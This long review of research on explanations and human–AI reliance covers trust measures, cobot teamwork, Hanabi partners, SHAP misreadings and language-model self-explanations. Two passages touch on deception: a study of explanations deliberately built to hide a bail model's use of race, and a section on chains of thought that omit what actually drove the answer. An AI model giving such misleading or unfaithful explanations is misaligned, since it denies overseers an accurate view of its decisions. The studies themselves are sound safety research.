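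Whether explanations help may also depend on what people already know. In the book reviews, people could recognise most of the AI's mistakes without help. A bad reason, such as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma, reveals a mistake only to someone who knows enough to find it odd.

Later studies have not changed this picture much. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) conclude that explanations have rarely brought the expected benefits.

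*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), Raees and Papangelis's review of 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, lists explanations based on features or examples among the methods that had no effect. The methods it lists as helpful include explanations in the form of deductive reasoning and techniques that make people stop and think before they accept an answer.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by between two and four percentage points because people followed correct advice more often. The share of correct advice they followed rose from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

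### What the measurements leave out

Many experiments ask people how much they trust a machine, but their answers are weak evidence of whether they use it well. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more trust followed the AI's advice more often, but trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Trust tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations and lower among those who used the underlying evidence.

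Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether that behaviour was appropriate. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) asked people how they related to the AI, including how much they trusted it. Their ratings correlated with accuracy (0.26) and almost as strongly with overreliance (0.22), so trying to raise the ratings could increase both. Ratings of helpfulness have a similar weakness. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, 70% of people found the AI helpful with beer reviews when it showed the hand-prepared explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

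Raees and Papangelis included only studies that measured behaviour, but these have limits too. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, who do short tasks online for pay. Nearly half of the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such participants are suitable for studying how non-experts judge beer reviews, but less suitable for predicting the behaviour of a radiologist, who knows more about the task and would face consequences for a mistake. The 2026 meta-analysis found that crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, though the 2024 one found no significant difference between types of participant.

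Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, so participants saw advice that no working system had produced. Researchers can then control exactly how often the advice is wrong, but they must also choose which cases it gets wrong, and that choice may affect the result. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the AI was equally accurate on beer and book reviews, yet explanations had opposite effects on how people handled its mistakes. If a simulated AI's mistakes are easier to spot than a real one's, an experiment will overstate how well people catch a real AI's mistakes.

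Measuring the two reliance rates also requires people to decide before they see the advice, as participants did in 20 of the 22 studies. Many people who use AI at work see its answer straight away. In the flat-price experiments, when people first estimated the prices themselves, seeing the model's weights no longer made them significantly worse at correcting it. Asking for a first decision may therefore make people more careful. If so, experiments that measure the two rates will underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in ordinary use.

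## Does seeing a machine teammate's rules improve teamwork?

A person taking advice can usually stop to think before acting on it, but someone who builds or cooks alongside a machine has to keep working, so reading its rules takes time away from the job. In experiments with two video games, seeing a machine teammate's full rules did not measurably improve the team's results, and explanations seem to have slowed the fastest players. A short phrase describing the machine's current job helped slower players. Being able to change the rules helped in one of two tasks.

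### How teamwork differs from taking advice

A machine teammate acts without waiting for approval, unlike a program that recommends admitting a patient and leaves the decision to the doctor. Its actions change the situation while the person is still busy. If the building helper goes for stone when the person was counting on wood, the person may only find out when the planks run out. Because there is no recommendation to accept or reject, researchers can't calculate switching and resisting rates as they do for advice. They usually measure what the team achieves, such as how long it takes to build a house.

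Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, draw on joint activity theory. According to this theory, people doing interdependent work need common ground (shared knowledge and assumptions), interpredictability (the ability to anticipate each other's actions) and directability (the ability to adjust what a partner does as conditions change). Showing a person the machine's rules could help with the first two. It helps with directability only if the person can change the rules or act in ways that affect what the rules make the machine do.

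Reading the rules also takes time, so the same display can help one person and slow down another, even if both understand it perfectly. Suppose a builder looks at the helper's rules 20 times during a job, for four seconds each time, and a wasted trip for materials takes 30 seconds. The builder spends 80 seconds reading, so the rules have to prevent at least three wasted trips to save time overall. A builder who would otherwise have made five wasted trips could save up to 70 seconds, but one who would have made only one would lose at least 50.

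### Watching a teammate in Minecraft

In the Minecraft experiments by Paleja and colleagues, a person and a cobot worked together on a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The cobot could collect materials and make tools and planks, but only the person could build. They shared materials through a chest and could not talk to each other. The person's screen always showed the cobot's view of the game.

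The researchers wrote the cobot's decision trees by hand and adjusted them in a pilot study with 30 people to make it a helpful partner. One tree inferred what the person was doing and stayed the same throughout, while the tree that chose the cobot's next job changed with each of the five phases of building. Anyone who wanted to follow the whole policy therefore had to read six small trees during a game.

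The first experiment tested whether explanations improved situational awareness. Its 48 participants watched three stretches of play, each about ten minutes long. One had no explanation, and another had short status phrases, such as "Chop Birch Wood" for the cobot's job and "Human is Building" for what it inferred the person was doing. The third showed the full trees, with the current branch highlighted. Play stopped every two minutes for participants to answer multiple-choice questions.

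| Level of awareness | Example of a question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | How many pieces of wood are in the chest? | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Does the robot use the amount of wood in the chest when it decides? | Phrase better than nothing, tree better than both |
| Projection | What will the robot do after its current action? | Tree better than nothing |

Paleja and colleagues think explanations did not improve perception because people could already see what both players were doing. The improvement in comprehension is less impressive than it sounds, because people who saw a tree could read which features the cobot uses, unlike people who saw a status phrase. Someone who had just read the tree's test about wood in the chest already had the answer to the example question. The projection result is more useful because people had to apply the tree to a new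 situation.

These participants were only watching, though, so they could study the tree for as long as they liked without holding up a building project. The experiment shows what people can learn from a displayed tree when studying it doesn't interfere with their work.

### Building with the cobot

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23 built the house themselves. Each first built it alone, then three times with the cobot: once with no explanation, once with status phrases and once with trees. The researchers told participants they were playing with three different agents, although the cobot's policy was the same every time. Half the participants saw explanations of both parts of the policy, and the other half saw only how the cobot chose its job.

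The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so Paleja and colleagues divided participants into 17 faster builders ("experts") and 13 slower ones ("novices").

The slower builders finished sooner with the status phrases than with no explanation. The trees did not speed them up, and they were significantly slower with trees than with phrases. The faster builders took longer with explanations than without. They were also slower when they saw both parts of the policy than when they saw only one, but the amount of information made no significant difference to the slower builders.

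Paleja and colleagues suggest that attending to the explanations hindered faster builders more than understanding the cobot better helped them. The cobot behaved helpfully, so an experienced player could probably guess most of what it would do. Fast builders who saw both parts of the policy were slower, which fits this account.

The evidence is indirect, however. Participants' answers to a standard workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between displays or between amounts of information. People may not have noticed the extra effort, or the explanations may have slowed them down in another way, for instance by encouraging them to coordinate with the cobot when they would have been quicker collecting materials themselves.

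The split into two groups is another reason for caution, because the researchers made it after seeing the data, although they based it on the separate solo build and not on the results they wanted to explain. The groups were small, and the slowdown among faster builders was barely statistically significant. Researchers would need to run another experiment, with the dividing line set in advance, to show that explanations help slower players and hinder faster ones.

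Both groups rated the cobot as more intelligent and felt closer to it when it came with trees than when it came without explanations. They also gave it higher scores for positive teammate traits and for how well they and the cobot worked together towards a goal. Trust rose significantly only among people who saw just the part of the policy that chose the cobot's job. Ratings of how fluently the team worked did not change significantly. Designers who relied only on these ratings would probably have chosen to display the trees, even though there was no sign that the trees helped either group build faster.

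### Reading the rules between games

Designers could show people the rules before or after a job, so that reading them doesn't take attention away from the work. Paleja and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of the cooking game Overcooked-AI, where participants saw the machine's tree only between games. The pruned trees were also tiny, with two or three end points.

The study had 50 participants, ten in each of five conditions. Each person played four games in each of two kitchens and tried to get the highest score they could in the last game. The first kitchen had the barrier, and in the second the players could choose whether to share ingredients. The researchers changed the game so that both players moved at the same time, because otherwise the machine's superhuman speed could have determined the score.

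| Machine teammate | What happened between games | First kitchen | Second kitchen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree the person could edit | The person changed the tree | Below the network | No significant difference from the network |
| Tree that kept training | The machine trained for five minutes, then the person saw its tree | Below the network | Below the network |
| Fixed tree, visible | The person looked at the tree | Below the network | Below the network |
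| Fixed tree, hidden | A short pause | Below the network | Below the network |
| Neural network | A short pause | Best | Best or joint best |

Comparing the visible and hidden trees is the clearest test of whether seeing the rules helps, because the machine's policy was the same in both. Paleja and colleagues found no measurable benefit in either kitchen, though with ten people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest one. There may also have been little to gain, because a person can probably learn most of a two-way choice by watching the machine for one game, and knowing that a partner's strategy is poor does not improve it.

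This result makes it harder to attribute the Minecraft findings to distraction alone. Participants in the cooking study had time to read a tiny decision tree without neglecting their cooking, and their scores still did not measurably improve. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, so reading during play could still distract people.

The network's high scores are weak evidence on whether a black box makes a better teammate, because its training scores showed that it was a stronger player than the trees before it played with any participants. A fair test would compare a readable policy and a black box of equal skill.

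### Changing a teammate's rules

A person who understands a machine's strategy can adapt to it, but may know a better one. Paleja and colleagues show this with a publicly available AI in another kitchen, where two players can save time by passing ingredients across a central counter. When a person began passing ingredients this way, the AI froze for about 80% of the remaining game and the team scored nothing. When the person gave up and worked separately, carrying ingredients around the kitchen as the AI did, the team scored 40. Reading the AI's rules might have led the person to give up sooner, but it would not have made the AI use the counter.

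In the editable condition, participants could add or remove tests in the tree, choose which feature each test used, and change the actions at the end points and their probabilities. For example, a player who wanted to make mixed soups might add a test for whether the person is holding an onion and have the machine fetch a tomato if so. The tree could have up to 16 end points, and participants had no time limit for editing.

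In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree scored higher than those who could only look at it, and they improved significantly over the four games. Teams whose machine trained between games also improved significantly, but they scored below teams with the network.

In the first kitchen, editing did not significantly improve scores. Scores fell after the first game and then rose, and in the last two games several people with edited trees beat the best score of any team with the network. Paleja and colleagues compare this pattern with Tuckman's model of human teams, in which performance often drops while members work out how to cooperate. Four games are too few to tell whether scores would have kept rising. The first tree was also closer to the network in skill than the second, so there may have been less for editing to improve.

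Editing a tree changes the machine as well as the person's understanding of it, so the benefit of editing may come entirely from the machine having a better policy. But someone has to understand at least part of a tree to improve it deliberately. In the second kitchen, participants who were more familiar with decision trees improved more over the four games. Paleja and colleagues conclude that readable models may be more useful to people with an engineering background.

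Usability ratings for the editing tool also varied widely, with an average of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Some people scored it above 75, which the researchers count as good, and others below 35, which they count as poor. A tool like this may therefore help some people direct a machine and leave others with no practical control over it. Even with editing, teams in the second kitchen scored far below two programs following the simple cooperative strategy that the researchers wrote by hand.

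People's ratings followed performance more closely than they had in Minecraft. Participants did not rate the five kinds of teammate differently in the first kitchen. In the second, they viewed the editable tree and the network more positively than the hidden tree. Paleja and colleagues do not report a significant difference in ratings between the visible and hidden fixed trees, so there is no clear sign that showing the rules alone made people like a teammate more.

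### Rule-based and learned partners in Hanabi

Other experiments test whether people prefer partners that follow hand-written rules to partners trained by reinforcement learning. Many of them use Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players build five coloured piles, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Players can see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player either plays a card, discards one, or uses a hint token to tell the partner which of their cards have a certain colour or number. The game ends after three wrongly played cards.

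Hints are scarce, so players infer more from a hint than its literal meaning. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes a common convention in which a player singles out one card to show that it is ready to play. If the hint is "this is your only red card", the partner should probably play it. A partner who doesn't know the convention may throw the card away. The convention works only if each player can predict how the other will interpret a hint.

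In 2021, researchers had people play with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules based on common human conventions, and with a program that learned to play through a method called Other-Play. People preferred SmartBot, although the learned program played strongly when paired with other programs. It was not clear whether people disliked learned partners in general or just this one.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of partners. Several members of the 2021 team also worked on this study. Each of the 241 participants played four games with one program and four with another, knowing them only as the first and second bot. Two of the eight programs were rule-based (SmartBot and one other), five were learned and one moved at random. After each set of games, participants rated statements about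 the teamwork, and six of those ratings made up a score out of 35.

Some of the highest ratings went to programs trained by off-belief learning. In its basic form, this method produces a player that relies only on information from the game, such as which cards a hint has revealed, and has no private conventions. Each more advanced version learns to play with the version before it. These results show that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

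SmartBot and the Other-Play program received similar ratings this time. Siu and colleagues say this largely supports the 2021 findings, but similar ratings are weaker evidence than a preference for SmartBot would have been. The Other-Play program and another learned program, Any-Play, were the best at playing with unfamiliar programs, yet people gave both low ratings. Researchers often treat skill with unfamiliar programs as a sign that a program will also work well with people, and the low ratings are a reason to be cautious about that assumption.

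### What people liked in a partner

Siu and colleagues also looked for features of a program's play that predicted its ratings. The team's score predicted them only weakly, even though participants earned more money for higher scores. With the random program excluded, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings.

Obvious mistakes seem to have mattered to participants, who could press a button whenever they thought a partner's move was questionable. In 43% of presses after a played card, the partner had already had enough information to know that the card could not be played. In 13% of presses after a discard, the partner had thrown away a card that it should have known was playable.

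Programs that discarded playable cards more often also got lower ratings. Siu and colleagues calculate that an increase of one percentage point in these discards goes with a nine-point drop in the rating. Only the random program made this mistake on more than about 0.5% of turns, so that figure goes beyond their data, and the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

Programs that used a wider variety of moves got higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.30 when the random program is left out. The random program used the widest variety of all and got the lowest ratings. Predictability alone isn't enough to make a good partner, since one that discarded a card on every turn would be predictable but unhelpful. People may want a partner whose moves make sense to them in each situation, which requires different moves in different situations.

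Another measure was how much information one player's move gives about the other player's next move. It is zero if a program completely ignores its partner's last move, and high if that move nearly determines its response. Ratings were highest for programs in the middle of this range. Siu and colleagues had expected this pattern, because a program that responds too closely to the last move may neglect plans that take several turns.

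These links are all weak to moderate, and they come from eight programs that differ in many ways at once. For example, a program that makes few obvious mistakes may also give clearer hints, and the experiment cannot show which of the two people valued. Siu and colleagues also expect the importance of variety to depend on the task, since a factory worker might want a partner that repeats the same action all day.

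### Readable rules or predictable play?

People can find a partner predictable without reading its rules. Attig and colleagues asked 94 students to play two games of Hanabi with each of three partners: another person, a program called Piers that used rules derived from human play, and a learned program called Rainbow. The students rated each partner on scales from 1 to 6.

| Average rating | Person | Rule-based program | Learned program |
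| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperativity overall | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Predictability | 3.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Sense of being a team | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| The student's own contribution | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

Students rated the rule-based program as predictable as the person and nearly as cooperative. They rated the learned program much lower on both. They thought they had contributed about the same amount with every partner, so they apparently did not blame themselves when the teamwork went badly.

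Among students who had the same kind of partner, those who found it more predictable also tended to rate it higher on the rest of the cooperativity scale. The correlations were 0.64 for the person, 0.71 for the rule-based program and 0.45 for the learned one. This does not prove that predictability makes people like a partner, because students who enjoyed the game may have rated everything highly.

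The experiment was not a fair comparison of rules and learning in general, because Rainbow had trained only with the rule-based program, and programs trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with others. Rainbow may have got low ratings because it played badly with people. The students also learned whether each partner was a person or a machine before rating them. This could have affected the comparison between the person and the programs but is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two programs.

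A machine partner may be readable without being rule-based. Kantack built a Hanabi program called Cyclone that judges each move by 12 factors described in ordinary terms, such as playing a playable card or discarding a card that is safe to lose. It learned how much weight to give each factor, partly from 376 of Kantack's own decisions. In a simplified example, a safe discard has a weight of 0.1 and playing a playable card has a weight of 1. If a card is certainly safe to discard and has a 50% chance of being playable, discarding it scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and playing it scores 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so Cyclone plays it. A person could follow that calculation even though the weights were learned.

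Cyclone won a contest in which 21 people each played two games with seven programs, with an average of 16.5 points. Pairs of people on a popular Hanabi website average about 17, although they may differ in skill from the people in the contest. The players did not know which program they had, and the contest measured scores, not preferences. Still, the result suggests that a program can combine learning, fairly readable reasoning and good play with people.

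The Hanabi results are therefore better evidence that people value sensible, predictable play than that they value readable rules. Participants in the 2025 experiment did not know what kind of program they were playing with. But one of the six statements in the teamwork rating was about predictability, so a predictable partner would have scored higher even if people did not care about predictability.

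The best evidence that people also like seeing the rules comes from the Minecraft study, where people rated the same cobot higher when they could see its decision trees. To separate the two preferences, researchers could pair people with partners of equal skill, make some partners more predictable than others, and show the rules to only half of each group. They could also record how long people look at the rules during play, to test directly whether attention explains the slower times in Minecraft.

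## Why do explanations mislead people without training?

A post-hoc explanation of a black box leaves a lot out, and people tend to fill the gaps with their own assumptions. In experiments, people overestimated how well they understood a model, and many approved a model that used race because its explanation didn't mention race. Training in AI doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes and can lead to different ones. Some explanations help people predict what a model will do, but people don't always like those explanations best.

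### How feature attribution works

Feature attribution is a common type of post-hoc explanation that gives each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to a single output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these scores from Shapley values, an idea from game theory. It takes the difference between the model's prediction for one person and its average prediction, and divides that difference among the person's features.

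Suppose a bank's model predicts a 60% risk of default for applicants who have missed a payment and want a large loan, and 20% for everyone else. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half want a large loan, and the two are unrelated. A quarter of applicants are therefore in the 60% group, and the average prediction is 30%.

Ana has missed a payment and wants a large loan, so the model predicts 60%. To divide the extra 30 points, the method adds her features one at a time:

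- **Missed payment first:** the average prediction for people who have missed a payment is 40%, so this feature adds 10 points. The large loan then adds 20.
- **Large loan first:** the large loan adds 10 points, and the missed payment then adds 20.

Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of +15. Asking for a smaller loan would lower Ana's predicted risk by 40 points, to 20%, because the model gives a high prediction only when both features are present. But she might conclude from the score that her risk would fall by only 15 points, to 45%. The score is a feature's share of one prediction and doesn't measure how that prediction would change if she changed the feature.

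The score also doesn't show what causes default. A smaller loan would change the model's prediction, but it might not make Ana any more likely to repay. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used real loan data. Having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven points, but that doesn't mean having another child helps people repay their debts.

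People do read scores in these ways. In *EUCA* (2021), all participants found feature attribution intuitive, and one planned to improve her health by targeting the factors with the highest scores. In preliminary results from *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021), people believed that Shapley scores showed them what to change to get a different outcome. When the researchers tested this, only descriptions of how the model worked and statements of what would have changed the result significantly helped.

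### Feeling sure until the results come in

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil described the "illusion of explanatory depth". People rated how well they understood various devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after having to explain them or apply what they knew. According to Chromik and colleagues, the illusion is weaker for facts, procedures and film plots. One suggested reason is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they know how it works. Another is that people can tell when they have recalled a capital city's name, but not when an explanation is complete. An explanation that lists named features with scores could encourage both mistakes.

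Chromik and colleagues tested whether SHAP scores produce this illusion. Participants, most of whom said they had no practical knowledge of AI, acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's prediction of each borrower's risk. Red and blue shading showed which features had raised or lowered the prediction. Participants could also load more requests and test made-up borrowers. Forty people took part on a video call with a researcher, and 107 took part alone online.

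They rated their understanding several times on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Stage | With a researcher | Alone online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

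The test had eight questions. On average, people with a researcher got 2.85 right and people online got 2.66, while random guessing would have scored 1.86.

Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only among people who took part with a researcher, and those people also spent longer writing. Seeing the test results significantly lowered ratings in both groups, though taking the test had not. A lender who reads explanations but never has to predict the model's output would not get this correction.

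The ratings and test scores may differ partly because they measured different things. A rating of 4 stood for understanding the relative importance of the features, while most of the test questions asked for the predicted risk to within a 20-point range. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions or made them worse. It does show that people's confidence after reading the explanations was a poor indicator of how well they did on the test.

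Explanations that seem clear may be especially likely to mislead. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on what explanations stated and what they left out. When people found an explanation easy to understand, they tended to do well on what it stated but badly on what it left out. For example, a chart may show that missed payments matter more to a bank's model than loan size. A reader can learn this and still wrongly assume a missed payment raises the predicted risk by the same amount for everyone.

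*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) proposes that people fill such gaps by projecting their own beliefs onto the AI, as they do with other people. Participants in its study also expected the AI to be right most of the time. Mistaken beliefs can be hard to correct. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, notes that such beliefs often support one another, and that learners defend them with arguments that some researchers call "knowledge shields".

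### Shortcuts people take with scores

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) studied how people reason with feature scores. They asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output, such as whether it would label a wine high or low quality. Each wine had five features, including its alcohol content and "vinegar taint".

Some students saw signed scores, with coloured bars showing which label each feature favoured. They all used the same method, which was to compare the total length of the bars on each side. Others saw importance scores, which showed how strongly each feature supported the model's answer but not what the answer was. They used several methods:

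- **Adding up:** they guessed from earlier wines which label each feature favoured, then weighed the scores against each other.
- **Matching:** they looked at the features with the highest scores and tried to remember a wine with similar values.
- **Reading scores as values:** they looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the wine itself. One student chose the first label whenever vinegar taint was more important than alcohol.
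- **Ignoring the scores:** they picked a few features that seemed to matter in general and disregarded the explanation.

People are wrong to read a feature's importance score as its value, because a feature can be important when its value is high or when it is low. Vinegar taint might get a high score in one wine because there is a lot of it and in another because there is hardly any, and the model might label the two wines differently.

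Bin Rawshan and colleagues ran a larger online experiment with 335 people, using data on wine, forests and incomes. They inferred each person's method by finding which simulated strategy best fit their answers. When importance scores were shown, the best fit was adding up in 37–39% of sessions, ignoring the scores in 22–35%, matching in 18–37%, and reading scores as values in only 3–7%. Ignoring the scores was therefore much more common than reading them as values, which was the worst misreading. These figures are estimates, and the simulation may have missed methods that the 20 students didn't use.

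The explanations did help people predict the model. Those who could see signed scores did significantly better than those who had never had explanations. But the signed scores add up to the model's answer, so a person can compare the bars correctly without learning anything about how the model judges wine. On questions without scores, people who had practised with either kind of score still did better than people who had practised without them, which is better evidence of understanding.

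These results come only from people who could already read the display. The researchers excluded another 165 people, about a third of those recruited, because they failed the comprehension questions at the start. A bank that shows scores to all its customers would also be showing them to people like those the study excluded.

### Explanations with no content

People can trust an explanation even when it gives no reason. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues that found this effect with "placebic" explanations, named after placebos. A placebic explanation for Ana might be "The model predicted a 60% risk because it analysed your application." This sentence contains the word "because" but would be equally true of any applicant and any prediction.

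If empty explanations can raise trust, a rise in trust after a real explanation may have nothing to do with its content. Researchers can test for this by giving one group an empty explanation as a placebo, as Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) did in a large experiment reported in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*. They found that feature attributions were only marginally useful to people making decisions and sometimes led to worse ones.

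### Explanations that leave out race

A detailed explanation that nearly always matches a model's output can still hide what the model depends on. Lakkaraju and Bastani showed this with a model for bail decisions in *How do I fool you?* (2019). They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should and should not use. The students most often chose previous jail terms and missed court dates as facts to use, and race and gender as facts to leave out.

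The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations in the form of rules, and measured how well each one matched the model:

fidelity = 1 − share of cases in which the explanation and the model give different outputs.

Forty-one students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

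| What the student saw | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each version had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

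An explanation can match a model this well without using race because other facts carry much of the same information. Suppose that in a set of records, all renters belong to one ethnic group and all home owners belong to another. A rule to detain the first group and a rule to detain renters then give the same output for every person in the records. The second rule explains the first with 100% fidelity without mentioning race. The two rules differ only for people who break the pattern, such as a home owner from the first group.

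The students reasoned sensibly. Their written answers show that they looked mainly for race and gender, and they rejected the model when they saw either its real rules or an explanation that included those features. This supports Rudin's argument for readable models over explained black boxes. It is also the reverse of her COMPAS example, where it was the explanation that used race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani chose their explanations to mislead, and a company with something to hide could do the same. They suggest letting people question the model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races. When six more students could explore explanations this way, only one trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate how well this method works, and the method depends on somebody thinking to ask about race.

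### Do people with AI training do better?

The law students knew something about bail but had no special training in machine learning. People with that training also misread explanations. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, the data scientists mentioned earlier over-trusted two popular explanation tools. According to Chromik and colleagues, they also failed to use the tools effectively to find problems in the data or the model. People trained in formal logic have shown similar overconfidence.

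Ehsan and colleagues compared 96 students on an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made the same moves and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in English, such as needing to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only announced its actions, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed five long, unlabelled decimals.

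The decimals were the robot's estimates of how good each possible action was. The robot took the action with the highest number, but no one could tell from the numbers why one action was better than another. Participants didn't know what the numbers were.

Both groups put unwarranted faith in the numbers. The students found the number robot harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, yet ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign of mathematical reasoning and thought they could use them to fix the robot if it failed. People without an AI background also found the numbers hard to understand, and some took this as evidence of intelligence. One wrote: "Because I could not understand [the] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." This group showed no clear preference between the robots on intelligence, but ranked the announcing robot above the number robot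 on the other four measures, including confidence and understandability.

Overall, the students had about twice the odds of giving the number robot a higher rank. Their training helped a few of them work out that each number stood for an action and that the robot chose the action with the highest number. But many others didn't know what the numbers meant and were still confident they could use them. The experiment recorded only opinions, so it can't show whether the students would have been better at predicting the robot's actions or repairing it.

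Training can also help people notice more in the same figure. Ehsan and colleagues describe a study in which business analysts took a model's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists also saw information about different types of error. Knowing about types of error helps when some mistakes are more serious than others, but someone with that knowledge may still misread an unfamiliar chart.

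### Explanations suited to the audience

Perhaps the fault lies less with the readers than with explanations designed for engineers. In 2019, Tim Miller, an AI researcher, drew on social science to describe how people explain things to each other. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) summarises three features of everyday explanation:

- **Contrastive:** people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Ana may want to know why the bank refused her and not her colleague on the same salary.
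- **Selective:** people don't expect a complete list of causes. Ana would probably be satisfied with one or two that made the difference.
- **Social:** an explanation is part of a conversation, so it depends on who is asking and what they know.

*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) illustrates the last of these with a 1983 BBC interview, in which a reporter asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that a proper answer depended on what the reporter already knew, and that any answer could lead to further questions.

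On this view, Ana's scores of +15 and +15 are a poor explanation even though they are correct. It would be better to tell her, "If you had asked for a smaller loan, your predicted risk would have been 20%." This is called a counterfactual explanation. It is short, compares what happened with something Ana cares about, and prevents her from thinking that a smaller loan would lower her predicted risk by only 15 points.

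But following Miller's principles does not guarantee understanding. Chromik and colleagues designed their loan table to be contrastive, selective and interactive. It let participants compare borrowers, left out effects of less than one percentage point, and let participants try out borrowers of their own. They still got fewer than three of the eight questions right on average.

It also doesn't help if people merely like the explanation. In the robot study, both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons highest overall. As in Lipton's example, a separate program had produced those reasons by imitating people, so they suited a lay audience but were not necessarily faithful to how the robot made its decisions. Ratings are still a common measure in newer research. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines how explanations written by language models affect people's perceived understanding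 and trust.

Some evidence suggests that suitable explanations improve performance. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of people working with computer agents, reports benefits from counterfactual explanations and shortcomings in confidence scores. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* directly tested how well people identify what to change, and found that counterfactual explanations made them better at it.

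But the same study found that counterfactual explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding and made them worse at applying what they had learned to other cases. The researchers suspect that the explanations drew attention to the few features a person could change. People handled other cases much better when they were given a description of how the whole model worked. Ana may need only one sentence about her loan, but a bank employee who has to anticipate the model's decisions about hundreds of applicants needs to know that the model gives a high prediction only when a missed payment and a large loan occur together.

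## Can people understand a language model from what it writes about itself?

A language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots, can explain its answers in ordinary English, which takes no training to read. But the explanation is separate from the algorithm that computes the answer, and it can leave out whatever decided that answer. Experiments have found that these explanations help readers predict a model's other answers, though far from perfectly. People also seem to be poor at telling which parts of a model's written reasoning influenced the rest.

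### Why the text is not the algorithm

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word. For each token, it passes all the text so far through its weights and calculates which tokens are likely to come next. Nobody can follow that calculation from input to output, so the model is a black box even when its writing is clear.

People can ask a model to explain an answer it has already given (a post-hoc explanation) or to write out intermediate steps before it answers (a chain of thought). The model computes its answer from text that includes those steps, so they can affect the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. Companies train reasoning models to write long chains of thought for difficult problems.

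This makes a chain of thought more likely to be faithful, but it doesn't guarantee it. The network still receives the question and may respond to something in it that doesn't appear in the steps. Suppose a bank has a language model assess Ana's loan application. The model writes that she has missed a payment and wants a large loan, and concludes that she is a high risk. Every step is true and the conclusion is reasonable, but the network may have reacted mainly to her postcode. The building helper can't have this problem, because its four rules never refer to a postcode.

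### Predicting the answer to a related question

A good explanation should help people predict what the model will do in other cases. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question with the model's answer and explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a related question. The researchers ask the model the related question and compare its answer with the reader's prediction.

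In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a wrong mental model of GPT-4.

Chen and colleagues score an explanation by its precision:

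precision = predictions that match the model's answers ÷ related questions for which the explanation supports a prediction.

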